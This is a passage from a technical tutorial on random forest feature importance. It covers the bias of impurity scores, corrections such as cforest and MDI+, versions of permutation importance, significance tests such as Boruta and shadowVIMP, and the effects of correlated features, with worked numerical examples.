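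Strobl and colleagues traced part of the bias to bootstrap sampling. They generated unrelated features and outcomes and tested them for association. The tests found about as many associations as expected by chance on the original tables, but too many on bootstrap samples of those tables, especially for features with many categories. Bootstrapping repeats some rows and omits others, which exaggerates small accidental patterns. Drawing a smaller sample without replacement avoids this. A larger table doesn't help, because the bootstrap sample grows with it.

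The effect was smaller in their reanalysis of real data, which covered 876 sites in plant RNA and 43 features, nearly all with four categories. The rankings largely agreed with earlier results, and the error rates differed by about one percentage point. The bias distorts a ranking mainly when features differ widely in their number of possible values, as they do in most business and medical tables.

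### Four noise columns in Chicago

The same thing happens in tables with more than 120 rows. In *Random forest variable importance in R*, Loess (2026) predicted the energy use per square foot of 2,583 large buildings in Chicago from five real features, then added four columns of random values and grew 500 trees with randomForest.

| Feature | Distinct values | Impurity importance (thousands) | Rank | Rank by permutation importance |
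|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property type | 12 | 1,913 | 1 | 1 |
| **Noise, 50 categories** | 50 | 1,352 | 2 | 8 |
| Community area | 49 | 975 | 3 | 2 |
| **Noise, 10 categories** | 10 | 445 | 4 | 7 |
| Year built | 145 | 408 | 5 | 5 |
| Floor area | 2,345 | 406 | 6 | 3 |
| **Noise, continuous** | 2,583 | 304 | 7 | 9 |
| Number of buildings | 23 | 69 | 8 | 4 |
| **Noise, coin toss** | 2 | 42 | 9 | 6 |

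The four noise columns received 36% of the total impurity importance. The noise column with 50 categories ranked above floor area, age and location. Loess repeated the exercise with eight seeds, drawing new noise for each, and this column ranked second every time. Under permutation importance, all four noise columns scored below zero and the five real features ranked highest.

The continuous noise column has by far the most distinct values, yet it scored lower than the noise column with only ten categories. This is probably because of splits deep in the trees. In a node of ten rows, many rows are the only ones in their category, so the program can group them almost freely to separate high outcomes from low ones. With a numerical column, it can only split the rows at a threshold.

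The problem also occurs in data without unordered categories. In *Beware Default Random Forest Importances*, a scikit-learn forest predicts the level of interest in apartment listings, and a column of random numbers ranks above the bedroom and bathroom counts.

### Corrections

**Unbiased splitting.** The function cforest, in the R package party, changes how trees choose their splits. At each node it tests every candidate feature for association with the outcome, using a test that accounts for the number of categories. It picks the feature with the smallest p-value, then looks for the best split on that feature. In the experiments of Strobl and colleagues, this removed the bias when rows were drawn without replacement. On the RNA data, cforest took 4.8 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for randomForest.

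**Subtracting the score of a shuffled copy.** Sandri and Zuccolotto proposed adding a shuffled copy of every column to the table. The copy has as many distinct values as the original but no connection with the outcome, so its importance estimates the bias, and they subtract it from the original's score. Their method doubles the table and repeats the whole procedure, 300 times on real data. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, found a way to do it in one forest. Their program reorders the row numbers once. At each node it draws candidates from the $p$ original features and their $p$ reordered copies, and it subtracts the impurity drop whenever it splits on a copy:

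$$\text{corrected importance}(j) = \text{drops from splits on } j \;-\; \text{drops from splits on the copy of } j.$$

A useless feature's corrected impurity score is as likely to be negative as positive. This allows a quick significance test, which mirrors all the negative scores around zero to estimate the distribution of scores for useless features. The test suits genetic data with thousands of features, but a table with ten features has too few negative scores to mirror.

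**Scoring on out-of-bag rows.** It seems natural to recalculate each impurity drop on the rows that the tree left out, but Li and colleagues explain why this fails. Dividing any set of rows into two groups almost always lowers its impurity, so useless splits still score above zero. Their alternative starts from another way of writing the same score. As a row moves down a tree, the average outcome changes at every split, and the changes at splits on feature $j$ add up to that feature's contribution $f_j(x_i)$ to the row's prediction. The impurity importance of $j$ in the tree, measured with the variance, equals

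$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f_j(x_i)\, y_i$$

over the rows the tree learned from. Li and colleagues calculate this average over the out-of-bag rows instead.

One of the four small trees used earlier to explain out-of-bag error shows the difference. It learned from loans A, B, C, C, E, G, H and H and predicts default if debt exceeds 10. Three of these eight rows are defaults, so the average at the root is 0.375, and debt contributes +0.625 to the prediction above the threshold and −0.375 below it. On the training rows, debt scores 3 × 0.625 / 8 = 0.234, which is the entire variance of the labels. The tree's sample left out D, who defaulted with a debt of 9, and F, who repaid with a debt of 14. The tree gets both wrong, and on these two rows debt scores (−0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × 0) / 2 = −0.188.

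Zhou and Hooker (2019), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, pursue the same aim with a different formula that combines training and out-of-sample rows. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, identifies what these methods have in common. Loecher also finds that SHAP values, which are popular for explaining single predictions, have a similar bias when the calculation includes a tree's own training rows.

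Li and colleagues compared the corrections on datasets where they knew which five features mattered. Their simulated dataset had 1,000 rows and 50 features. The features had between 2 and 51 distinct values, and the informative ones were among the ten with the fewest. They also used real measurements from 3,912 regions of the fruit fly genome, with simulated outcomes. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen informative feature ranks above a randomly chosen useless one, for fully grown trees, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

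| Score | Simulated features, classes | Simulated features, numbers | Genome features, classes | Genome features, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Impurity drops on out-of-bag rows | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| ranger's corrected impurity | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| cforest | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
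| Zhou and Hooker's score | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Li and colleagues' score | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

On the simulated features, plain impurity importance did much worse than chance because it consistently ranked useless many-valued features above the informative ones. In the second column, no method did much better than chance. The noise there had 100 times the variance of the signal, so the informative features were hard to detect even without the bias. Requiring at least 100 rows per leaf raised plain impurity importance's score from 0.60 to 0.88 on the genome classification data, which makes larger leaves the easiest partial remedy.

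**MDI+.** Agarwal and colleagues use their equation to rebuild the score. A tree is equivalent to a linear regression on columns that encode its splits, so they can improve the regression and then measure each feature's share of it. Their method, MDI+, takes four steps for each tree.

1. Turn every split into a column that records which side each row falls on, and add the original features as further columns. Use all rows, including those the tree left out.
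2. Fit a regression of the outcome on these columns, with a penalty that shrinks the coefficients.
3. For each feature, predict every row using only that feature's columns, with all others set to their averages. The coefficients for a row come from a fit that excludes it.
4. Compare these predictions with the outcomes, using $R^2$ or another measure that suits the data, such as log-loss for classes.

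The importance is the average over all trees. In simulations based on four real tables, MDI+ often separated informative from useless features more than 10% better than the closest competitor, usually permutation importance or the score of Li and colleagues. Agarwal and colleagues also ranked 5,000 genes by how well they predict the response of 472 cancer cell lines to 24 drugs, on each of 32 random splits of the data. For 22 of the drugs, MDI+ placed the fewest distinct genes in its top ten across the splits. The gene MDM2, a known predictor of the response to one drug, ranked 17th with MDI+, 35th with plain impurity importance and 53rd with permutation importance. *Local MDI+* (2025) extends the method to single predictions.

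Each correction did well in its own inventors' tests, so how the corrections rank against each other is less certain than their advantage over the uncorrected score. None of them fully solves the separate problem of correlated features. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (Fröhlich, Durst and Behr, 2025) gives a simple example in which three useless features, each correlated with both useful ones, have the highest impurity importance.

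### Which forest the score describes

An auditor usually has to explain an existing forest, but most of the corrections describe a different one. Cforest grows its own trees. Ranger's corrected score comes from a forest that sometimes splits on shuffled columns, which can make its predictions worse. *Determinants of mutation susceptibility along the genome are largely invariant* therefore uses one forest for prediction and another only for the corrected scores. MDI+ keeps the original splits but replaces the leaf averages with a regression, and the regression predicted better than the forest for 23 of the 24 drugs. This makes MDI+ better suited to finding genes than to describing a forest already in use.

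The scores of Li and colleagues and of Zhou and Hooker can be computed without changing the forest, but they require a record of which rows each tree was trained on. Ranger keeps this record only if the user sets `keep.inbag = TRUE` when growing the forest.

### What the software gives by default

| Software | Importance without further settings | Corrected impurity importance |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | plain impurity importance, as shares of 1 | not the default |
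| randomForest (R) | plain impurity importance, as totals | none |
| ranger (R) | none | `importance = "impurity_corrected"` |
| tree.interpreter (R) | does not grow forests | Li and colleagues' score, for ranger forests |
| imodels (Python) | depends on the model | MDI+ |

No widely used forest package gives a corrected score by default. The scikit-learn example script, *plot forest importances* on GitVerse, starts with the plain score, then switches to permutation importance because it isn't biased towards features with many values. In ranger, the user has to choose a score, because the default is "none". The other settings listed on the help page reproduced by Quantargo are "impurity", "impurity_corrected" and "permutation". The current release on CRAN is version 0.18.0, published in January (Wright, 2026, *ranger*). Ranger's fast significance test stops with an error if the user supplies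 plain impurity scores, as shown in Debian's *importance.R* source file.

If a report ranks the features of a scikit-learn or randomForest forest without naming the method, the ranking most likely uses the plain impurity score. An auditor can quickly check the ranking by writing the number of distinct values next to each feature. If the ranking roughly follows those numbers, the auditor can add a few random columns with similar numbers of distinct values, retrain the forest, and distrust any real feature that ranks below them.

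## Ranking features by shuffling them

The impurity score comes from the rows that the trees learned from, which is why useless features can score highly. Permutation importance, which Breiman also introduced, can use rows that the trees have not seen. A program takes the finished forest, shuffles the values of one feature among the rows, leaves the other columns alone and predicts again. The rise in error is the feature's importance. If $L$ is the error on one row, such as the squared difference between outcome and prediction, and $x_i^{(j)}$ is row $i$ after feature $j$ has changed places, then

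$$\text{PI}(j) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{(j)})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

Shuffling a column gives the trees values from that column that are unrelated to each row's outcome. Deleting the column would not work, because the trees need a value at every split that uses it.

### Shuffling the loans

The forest averages the predictions of Tree 1 and Tree 2. It fits all eight loans, so its error before shuffling is 0. Suppose a shuffle reverses the order of the incomes.

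| Loan | Default | Debt | Shuffled income | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 12 | 70 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 15 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 9 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| E | 0 | 6 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 14 | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| G | 0 | 3 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| H | 0 | 8 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The average error is 3.5/8, so this shuffle gives income an importance of 0.438. A shuffle that only swaps neighbours (A with B, C with D and so on) gives 0.031.

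The eight incomes have 40,320 possible orders, but averaging over all of them takes only 64 predictions, because each income is equally likely to land in each row. Loan A gets the correct prediction of 1 with any of the four lowest incomes, 0.5 with an income of 40, and 0 with any of the three highest. Its expected squared error is therefore (0.25 + 3)/8 = 0.406, and C and D have the same value. The error is 0.531 for F, 0.125 for H, and 0 for B, E and G, whose debts are too low for either tree to predict a default. The average over the eight loans is 0.234, and the same calculation for debt also gives 0.234.

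Both numbers equal the forest's impurity scores, but only by coincidence. For Tree 1 alone, shuffling gives 0.313 for income and 0.219 for debt, while the impurity scores are 0.281 and 0.188. The example uses the rows the trees learned from to keep the arithmetic short. A real run should use unseen rows.

### One name, several calculations

Software packages use the name permutation importance, or mean decrease in accuracy (MDA), for several different calculations. In *MDA for random forests*, Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021) read the code of four popular packages and found that people use the versions interchangeably.

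| Version | Rows | Whose error | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | out-of-bag | the forest's | Breiman's 2001 paper; an option in randomForestSRC (R) |
| Per-tree average | out-of-bag | each tree's, then averaged | ranger, randomForestSRC |
| z-score | out-of-bag | as above, divided by a standard error | randomForest |
| Whole model | any, preferably a test set | the forest's | scikit-learn; an option in randomForestSRC |

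**Pooled votes.** In Breiman's version, the program shuffles the feature among each tree's out-of-bag rows and records the tree's predicted class for each row. After the last tree, every row receives the class with the most out-of-bag votes. The score is the percentage rise in the misclassification rate, $100\,(e_j - e)/e$, where $e$ is the rate without shuffling and $e_j$ is the rate with feature $j$ shuffled. Dividing by $e$ does not change the order of features within a forest, but it prevents comparisons between forests. An 8-point rise scores 200 when $e$ is 4% and 33 when $e$ is 24%.

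**Per-tree average.** Here the program calculates the rise in error separately for each tree, on that tree's out-of-bag rows $O_b$, and averages the results:

$$\text{PI}(j) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{1}{|O_b|}\sum_{i\in O_b}\Big[L\big(y_i, T_b(x_i^{(j)})\big) - L\big(y_i, T_b(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

A tree that never splits on the feature contributes zero. Writers often mistake this version for Breiman's original 2001 definition. *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (2015) presents it that way, for example, whereas *Understanding Random Forests* gives the pooled formula.

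The per-tree and pooled versions can rank features differently. Suppose 100 trees vote on each row of a two-class table, and 90 of them are right every time. Shuffling the first feature makes 20 of those 90 wrong on every row, while shuffling the second makes 60 of them wrong on one row in ten. The per-tree version ranks the first feature higher, with a score of 0.20 against 0.06. The pooled version ranks the second higher. It gives the first feature a score of zero, because the 70 trees that are still correct outvote the other 30, and the second a score of 0.10, because the forest's decision becomes wrong on 10% of the rows.

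With squared error, the versions give scores of different sizes even when they rank the features the same way. Bénard and colleagues calculated the value each score approaches as the table grows, for trees that learn the true relationship. If the features are independent, a feature's original and shuffled values are two independent draws, and the difference between two draws has twice the variance of one. The per-tree and whole-model scores therefore approach twice the variance that the model would lose without the feature. In the pooled version, each tree has its own shuffle, so the forest's average approaches the mean prediction over all the feature's values, and the score approaches the lost variance without the doubling. For the outcome $3x_1 + x_2$ from the previous section, the pooled scores approach 0.75 and 0.083, like the impurity scores, and the other two versions approach 1.5 and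 0.167. When features depend on each other and interact, the limits differ by more than a constant factor, so the ranking can change.

**The z-score.** R's randomForest divides the per-tree average by its standard error across trees, unless the user sets `scale=FALSE`, according to R Documentation's *Extract variable importance measure*. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the single-tree scores, then

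$$z_j = \frac{\text{PI}(j)}{\sigma/\sqrt{B}}.$$

Suppose that over 500 trees one feature's score averages 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.050, and another's averages 0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.010. Their z-scores are 4.5 and 8.9, so scaling reverses their order. Bénard and colleagues object that a feature with no influence can get a high z-score just because its scores hardly vary. A participant in the mailing-list thread *randomForest* recalls that Breiman scaled the scores because this greatly reduced the bias caused by different numbers of possible splits. According to the same thread, the forest object stores the unscaled scores, and the `importance()` function scales them. Two analysts with the same forest can therefore report different rankings if one reads the stored scores and the other calls the function.

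Scikit-learn's *permutation_importance* gives every tree the same shuffled column and scores the whole forest on whatever rows the user supplies. It works for any model, so a user can compare a forest with boosted trees on the same rows. Setting rows aside for scoring leaves fewer for training, which is why Bénard and colleagues prefer the out-of-bag versions.

### Breiman's two examples

Breiman's first dataset recorded how 435 members of the US Congress voted on 16 issues, and the forest had to predict each member's party. Shuffling the votes on issue 4 tripled the error. A forest that used issue 4 alone had a test error of 4.3%, about the same as with all 16 issues, so here the feature with the highest score was the only one the forest needed.

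The second table, on diabetes, had 768 rows and 8 features. Feature 2 had by far the highest importance, followed by feature 8 and then feature 6. Breiman then grew forests on selected features only, 100 times for each selection, testing on a random tenth of the rows.

| Features used | Test error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 29.7% |
| 2 and 8 | 29.4% |
| 2 and 6 | 26.4% |
| All eight | 23.1% |

Feature 8 ranked second but hardly helped once the forest had feature 2, while feature 6 ranked lower but helped much more. Breiman's explanation was that feature 8 carries some of the same information as feature 2, an effect the next section examines. The paper introduces this explanation by mistakenly naming feature 6 as the one that "is no help", but the error rates and the rest of the paragraph point to feature 8.

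Permutation importance measures how much a particular trained forest relies on a feature. It doesn't measure how much worse a new forest would do without that feature, so Breiman had to grow new forests to find out.

### Which error to measure

The choice of loss can decide whether a feature appears to matter. Suppose 1% of transactions are fraudulent and the forest never gives any transaction a fraud probability above 50%. Its accuracy is 99%, and if no shuffle pushes a probability above 50%, every feature scores zero. The forest may still rank transactions well, and a score based on ROC AUC would show which features it uses to rank them. A lender who acts on probabilities should use the Brier score or log-loss, but log-loss becomes infinite when every tree gives the true outcome zero probability. This happened in the shuffle above, when loan A received an income of 70 and both trees predicted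 repayment.

*Random Jump Forests* (2026) makes a similar point about forests that predict the probability that a patient will be in each of several states over time. Its importance score responds to changes in those probabilities, so it can miss a feature that changes the rates of moving between states but not the probabilities.

Scikit-learn uses the model's default measure, which is $R^2$ for regression, unless the user chooses another. The resulting scores are not shares of explained variance, though they are easy to misread that way. In a noise-free version of the $3x_1 + x_2$ example, the outcome's variance is 0.833 and shuffling $x_1$ raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1.5, so $R^2$ falls by 1.8, from 1 to −0.8. The scores also need not add up to the model's $R^2$. In the example in scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, which uses another diabetes table, the model had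 an $R^2$ of 0.356, but its four clearly important features scored 0.204, 0.176, 0.088 and 0.056, which add up to 0.524.

### Which rows, and how many shuffles

Permutation importance measured on training rows has much the same fault as the impurity score. A fully grown forest memorises even random outcomes, and shuffling a useless column spoils the memorised answers, so the column seems important. On unseen rows, the column's score would vary around zero. A feature that scores highly on training rows but near zero on test rows has mostly helped the forest fit noise.

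Permutation scores can be too high even on unseen rows if the trees were grown using information about those rows' outcomes. This happens with ranger's option for sorting categories, which orders them once, before growing any tree, by the outcomes of the whole table. *ShadowVIMP* (Müller, Hornung and colleagues, 2026) found that useless features with many categories then get permutation scores above zero, even on out-of-bag rows.

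A feature that scores low in a poor model may be very important in a good one, so the scikit-learn documentation recommends checking the forest's accuracy on held-out data before computing importance scores.

For the loans, the importance of income from one shuffle has a standard deviation of about 0.12, half the score itself. Averaging five shuffles, scikit-learn's default, reduces this to 0.053, and 100 shuffles reduce it to 0.012. Larger tables need fewer shuffles because each one averages over many rows. Each shuffle of each feature requires a full set of predictions. With 60 features, five shuffles and 10,000 rows, that is 3 million predictions, or about 35 minutes at the speed of the default forest on BeyondArena.

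### Separating real scores from noise

A useless feature rarely scores exactly zero. One of the four small trees used earlier to explain out-of-bag error predicts default if debt exceeds 10, and it misclassifies both loans it left out, D and F. Swapping their debts makes both predictions correct, so debt scores −1 in that tree. Chance effects like this average out slowly. *Asymptotic Unbiasedness of the Permutation Importance Measure in Random Forest Models* (2019) shows that the out-of-bag score is unbiased in large tables under certain conditions. It also shows that how well the score separates useful from useless features depends on the number of rows, the number of trees and the noise in the outcome.

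Random columns can check a shuffling-based ranking, just as they can check an impurity ranking. A single random column is a weak check, because a useless feature will score higher than it about half the time. With 19 random columns, a useless feature scores higher than all of them only one time in 20, provided that the columns have about as many distinct values as the feature.

**The z-score test.** Breiman and Adele Cutler suggested treating the z-score as a standard normal variable, so that a value above 1.64 would be significant at the 5% level. Strobl and Zeileis (2008), in *Danger*, tested this on simulated tables of 100, 200 and 500 rows with one useful feature out of five, using forests of 100, 200 and 500 trees. The test detected the useful feature more often as the number of trees increased, though the user can choose that number freely. It detected the feature less often as the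 number of rows increased, and never with many rows and few trees. The standard error in the z-score measures how much the score varies between trees, not between tables. Strobl and Zeileis concluded that the test's significance statements are invalid.

The **Altmann test** repeatedly shuffles the outcome column, grows a new forest, and records the importance scores. A feature's p-value is the share of repetitions in which it scored at least as high as in the real data. Wright's documentation, *ranger variable importance p-values*, cites the inventors' recommendation of 50 to 100 repetitions and explains that ranger adds 1 to the numerator and denominator of this fraction. With 100 repetitions, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/101, or about 0.01.

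The **Janitza test**, also called Vita, is the fast test mentioned earlier for corrected impurity scores. It mirrors negative scores around zero. To use it with permutation importance, the user splits the table in half, grows a forest on each half, and scores each forest on the other half. The function in Wright's *Hold-out random forests* does this in ranger. Ordinary out-of-bag scores do not suit this test because useless features' scores are not symmetric around zero.

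**Boruta** adds a shuffled copy of every column, called a shadow, then grows a forest and records the highest z-score among the shadows. Each real feature that scores higher gets a hit. After many runs with new shadows, Boruta accepts features with hits in significantly more than half the runs and drops those with hits in significantly fewer than half.

The R package rfvimptest shuffles one feature at a time, grows a new forest and calculates the feature's importance again. It stops early once the result is clear. The amount of computation rises quickly with the number of features.

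### How often the tests are wrong

Degenhardt, Seifert and Szymczak (2017), in *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets*, ran several of these methods on tables of 100 rows and 5,000 useless features. The median number of features selected was zero for the Janitza test, four or five for Boruta, and ten for a plain test that shuffled the outcome 500 times. Chance predicts about ten for the plain test, because it accepted any feature that beat all 500 shuffled runs, and each useless feature had a 1/501 probability of doing so. On real data with 12,592 genes, the plain test took over 70 hours, Boruta under two hours and the Janitza test under six minutes.

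Müller and colleagues compared Boruta, the Janitza test and rfvimptest with their own method, shadowVIMP. Like Boruta, shadowVIMP adds shadows, but it shuffles whole rows of them together, so correlated features have equally correlated shadows. It compares each feature with its own shadow. For each design, the researchers generated 100 datasets of 100 rows and grew forests of 10,000 trees. The first figure in each cell is the share of useful features found, and the second is the share of useless features wrongly selected. All methods except Boruta had a target rate of 5% for wrong selections.

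| Simulated table | shadowVIMP | Boruta | Janitza | rfvimptest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 features, 30 useful | 92.2% / 1.9% | 70.1% / 0.1% | 85.5% / 5.2% | not run |
| 5,000 features, 150 useful | 99.0% / 1.4% | 82.6% / 0.0% | 89.7% / 5.0% | not run |
| 10 numerical features, 5 useful | 96.0% / 4.2% | 98.2% / 11.8% | not run | 95.6% / 5.0% |
| 5 features with 2 to 20 categories or continuous, 1 useful | 96.0% / 3.8% | 47.0% / 5.2% | not run | 92.0% / 5.5% |
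| 12 features, 4 of them correlated, none useful | – / 5.6% | – / 17.2% | not run | – / 15.1% |

Boruta checks for significance after every run without correcting for the repeated checks, so it selects too many useless features when the table is small. In the design with categorical features, it missed the useful two-category feature in more than half of the tables, probably because the highest-scoring shadow was often the copy of the 20-category feature, whose score varies most by chance. In the last design, it selected each of the correlated useless features in 34–37% of the tables, and each of the other useless features in 5–11%. Correlated useless features tend to score slightly above zero, but their shadows do not, because they are shuffled separately. Rfvimptest has the same weakness.

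A 5% error rate still produces many false findings in a table with many features. In the first design, the Janitza test selected about 260 useless features and about 26 useful ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction aims to keep the share of selected features that are useless at 5%. After applying it, Müller and colleagues measured a share of 10.3% for the Janitza test and 4.6% for shadowVIMP.

For a business or medical table with 10 to 100 features, shadowVIMP looks like the best choice, though the evidence comes from its inventors and covers tables of only 100 rows. Boruta is adequate for a first screening if the features are similar in kind and someone rechecks the selected ones.

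### Confidence intervals

A significance test does not show how precise a score is, and the standard deviations that software prints cover only part of the uncertainty. Scikit-learn's standard deviation measures the spread between individual shuffles of the same rows in the same forest. In the diabetes run above, the top feature had a mean score of 0.204 with a standard deviation of 0.050 over 30 shuffles. The standard error of that mean is only 0.050/√30 = 0.009, but it does not measure how the score would change with other test rows or another forest.

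To allow for the limited number of test rows, calculate the rise in error $d_i$ for each row, averaged over many shuffles. An approximate standard error of the importance is then

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\text{sd}(d_1, \dots, d_n)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

If the eight loans were test rows, $d_i$ for income would be 0.406 for A, C and D, 0.531 for F, 0.125 for H and 0 for the rest. The importance is their mean, 0.234, with a standard error of 0.079 and a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 0.42. Income clearly matters to this forest, but eight rows are too few to establish how much.

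This interval applies to one fixed forest, which is what an auditor of a model in use needs. A researcher who wants to know what predicts default in general must also grow new forests. Müller and colleagues did this 1,000 times on data from 333 people, some with cognitive impairment, using 130 features, mostly biomarkers. The scores varied considerably between forests, even with 10,000 trees each, so the top of the ranking from a single run depended partly on chance.

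Regrowing a forest on the same rows shows only the effect of the random seed. To include the effect of the training data, one can regrow the forest on random subsets of the rows, drawn without replacement so that no tree is tested on a copy of a row it learned from.

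## Features that carry the same information

Impurity and permutation scores rate one feature at a time and can mislead when several columns hold the same information. Suppose someone adds an exact copy of income to the loan table, and Tree 2 uses the copy while Tree 1 keeps the original. The forest's predictions for the eight loans stay the same, but the average permutation scores over all possible shuffles change.

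| Shuffled column | Rise in squared error |
|---|---|
| Income | 0.078 |
| Copy of income | 0.055 |
| Income and its copy, in the same order | 0.234 |
| Debt | 0.234 |

A ranking of single columns now puts debt first, with three times the score of income, although the forest relies on the two equally. When a program shuffles only one of the income columns, the tree that uses the other column still predicts correctly, so the forest's error on a misjudged loan is 0.5 instead of 1, and the squared error is a quarter as large. Tree 1 alone would score 0.313 for income and Tree 2 alone 0.219, and the forest's two scores are a quarter of these. An important feature can therefore rank very low because the forest spreads its reliance over several columns, an effect called masking.

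### Combinations that do not occur

Shuffling can also overstate a feature's importance. If income is shuffled without its copy, a borrower may earn 20 according to one column and 70 according to the other. Real tables have milder versions of this problem. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the example of children recorded as retired. The forest has to extrapolate to such rows, and its errors there count towards the feature's importance.

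Hooker and Mentch (2019) measured the effect in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. They generated tables of 2,000 rows with ten features between 0 and 1 and the outcome

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \text{noise},$$

in which $x_6$ has no effect and the noise is very small. They proved that the expected permutation score in a fitted linear model is proportional to the squared coefficient times the feature's variance, whatever the correlations. The first five features should therefore tie, below $x_9$ and $x_{10}$.

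When the features were independent, a linear model, a random forest and a small neural network all ranked them in this order. Hooker and Mentch then gave $x_1$ and $x_2$ a correlation of 0.9. The linear model's order did not change, but the forest's scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ rose above those of the equally strong $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, and often above that of the stronger $x_9$. Out-of-bag scores were inflated in the same way. The neural network's scores were also too high, but when Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found inflated scores only for the forest.

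In another run, $x_1$ and $x_2$ had coefficients of only 0.8, so they should have ranked below $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$. In small tables, even a modest correlation moved them above those three. Adding rows corrected the ranking when the correlation was weak, but with a strong correlation the error persisted at 5,000 rows.

The shape of the leaves explains the errors. Suppose the outcome equals $x_1$, and $x_2$ is useless but closely follows $x_1$, so the training rows lie along the diagonal of a square. If a row has both features at 0.9 and shuffling changes its $x_2$ to 0.1, the row moves to an empty corner of the square. Every leaf is a rectangle that contains training rows, so the leaf that covers this corner must reach the diagonal. It can reach up the right-hand edge to rows with outcomes near 0.9, or along the bottom edge to rows with outcomes near 0.1. If half the trees do each, the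 forest's prediction falls from 0.9 to about 0.5 although the true outcome has not changed, which makes the useless feature appear important. Hooker and Mentch saw this pattern when they mapped the predictions of forests grown on 200 such rows.

Extrapolation does not always affect a forest much, because its predictions cannot leave the range of the training outcomes. Borgonovo and colleagues compared models of 506 Boston house prices, whose variance is 84. In a linear regression with interaction terms, shuffling a land-zoning feature raised the squared error by about 220. Restricting the shuffle to plausible values cut the increase to 0.72. The same restriction changed the forest's scores far less.

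### Stand-ins in early splits

Correlated features also gain importance while the trees are growing. Strobl, Boulesteix, Kneib and colleagues (2008) studied this in *Conditional variable importance for random forests* by simulating twelve features. The first four had pairwise correlations of 0.9. Two of them had strong effects, one had a weak effect and one had none. The next four had effects of the same sizes but were independent, and the last four had no effect.

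When several features were candidates for the first split, trees split on the weak and useless members of the correlated group more often than on the strong independent features. The first split depends only on how well each feature predicts the outcome by itself, and a useless feature that is highly correlated with two strong ones predicts it well. Later splits correct part of this, because the tree may already have split on the influential features. But each split accounts only for the features used above it on its own branch, so some preference for the weak and useless features remains.

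A useless feature can even rank above the features that determine the outcome. In the example from Fröhlich and colleagues mentioned earlier, the outcome is $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise, and three useless features outrank both $x_1$ and $x_2$. All features have a variance of 1, each useless feature has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$ and with $x_2$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The covariance with the outcome is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for $x_1$ and 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 for a useless feature, so the useless feature is the better predictor on its own. When Fröhlich and colleagues raised the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8, each one's covariance with the outcome rose to 1.8 and they returned to the top of the ranking.

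*Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (Bladen, Cutler and Wisler, 2025) describes the same effect for features that all matter. Suppose four features each have a coefficient of 2, and two of them are nearly identical. A linear regression estimates the effects of those two jointly, but a tree splits on one feature at a time, so either one appears to have a coefficient of 4. Trees therefore split on the pair early and often. If the pair's coefficients have opposite signs, the effects nearly cancel, so splitting on either feature gains little and their scores are too low.

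### When scores are too low and when they are too high

Correlated features can receive too little importance or too much, so papers on this subject can seem to contradict each other. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that they receive too little, while Hooker and Mentch found that they receive too much. A rough calculation shows when each happens.

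If $k$ nearly identical columns carry a single effect and the trees use them equally, shuffling one column moves the prediction by only $1/k$ of the full change. Its importance score, measured by squared error, is therefore about $1/k^2$ of what a single column carrying the whole effect would get. With ten near-copies, each scores about a hundredth as much. This masking is the main effect in tables like this, such as those with many repeated measurements of the same quantity.

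If each of the $k$ columns instead adds its own effect in the same direction, the total effect is $k$ times as large. This offsets the sharing, so each column scores about as much as an equally strong independent feature. The trees also split on the correlated columns more often, which pushes their scores higher. The scores therefore tend to be too high, especially with few rows and strong correlation. A column that has no effect of its own but is correlated with one that does can only be overrated, since its correct score is zero.

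### Two questions with different answers

These calculations treat a feature's role in the formula as the correct standard, but another standard is what the feature adds once the others are known. Strobl and colleagues illustrate the difference with hospitals. Hospitals with more surgical complications also have higher death rates, because hospitals that treat serious cases have more of both. The association disappears among equally ill patients. A model without data on severity would therefore rightly rely on complication rates, which add little or nothing once severity is included.

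- **Marginal importance** measures how much a model's predictions suffer when a feature loses its connection with everything else. It answers the question "What does this model use?"
- **Conditional importance** measures what the feature contributes beyond the information in the other features. It answers the question "What helps to predict the outcome, given everything else?"

A linear model lets us calculate both exactly. Let the outcome be $x_1 + x_2 + 0.5x_3$ plus noise, where every feature has variance 1, $x_1$ and $x_2$ have correlation 0.9, and $x_3$ is independent. Then $x_2$ leaves only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 of the variance of $x_1$ unexplained. The table shows the rise in squared error for a model that has learned the formula perfectly.

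| Procedure | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁ and x₂ together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffling | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 7.6 |
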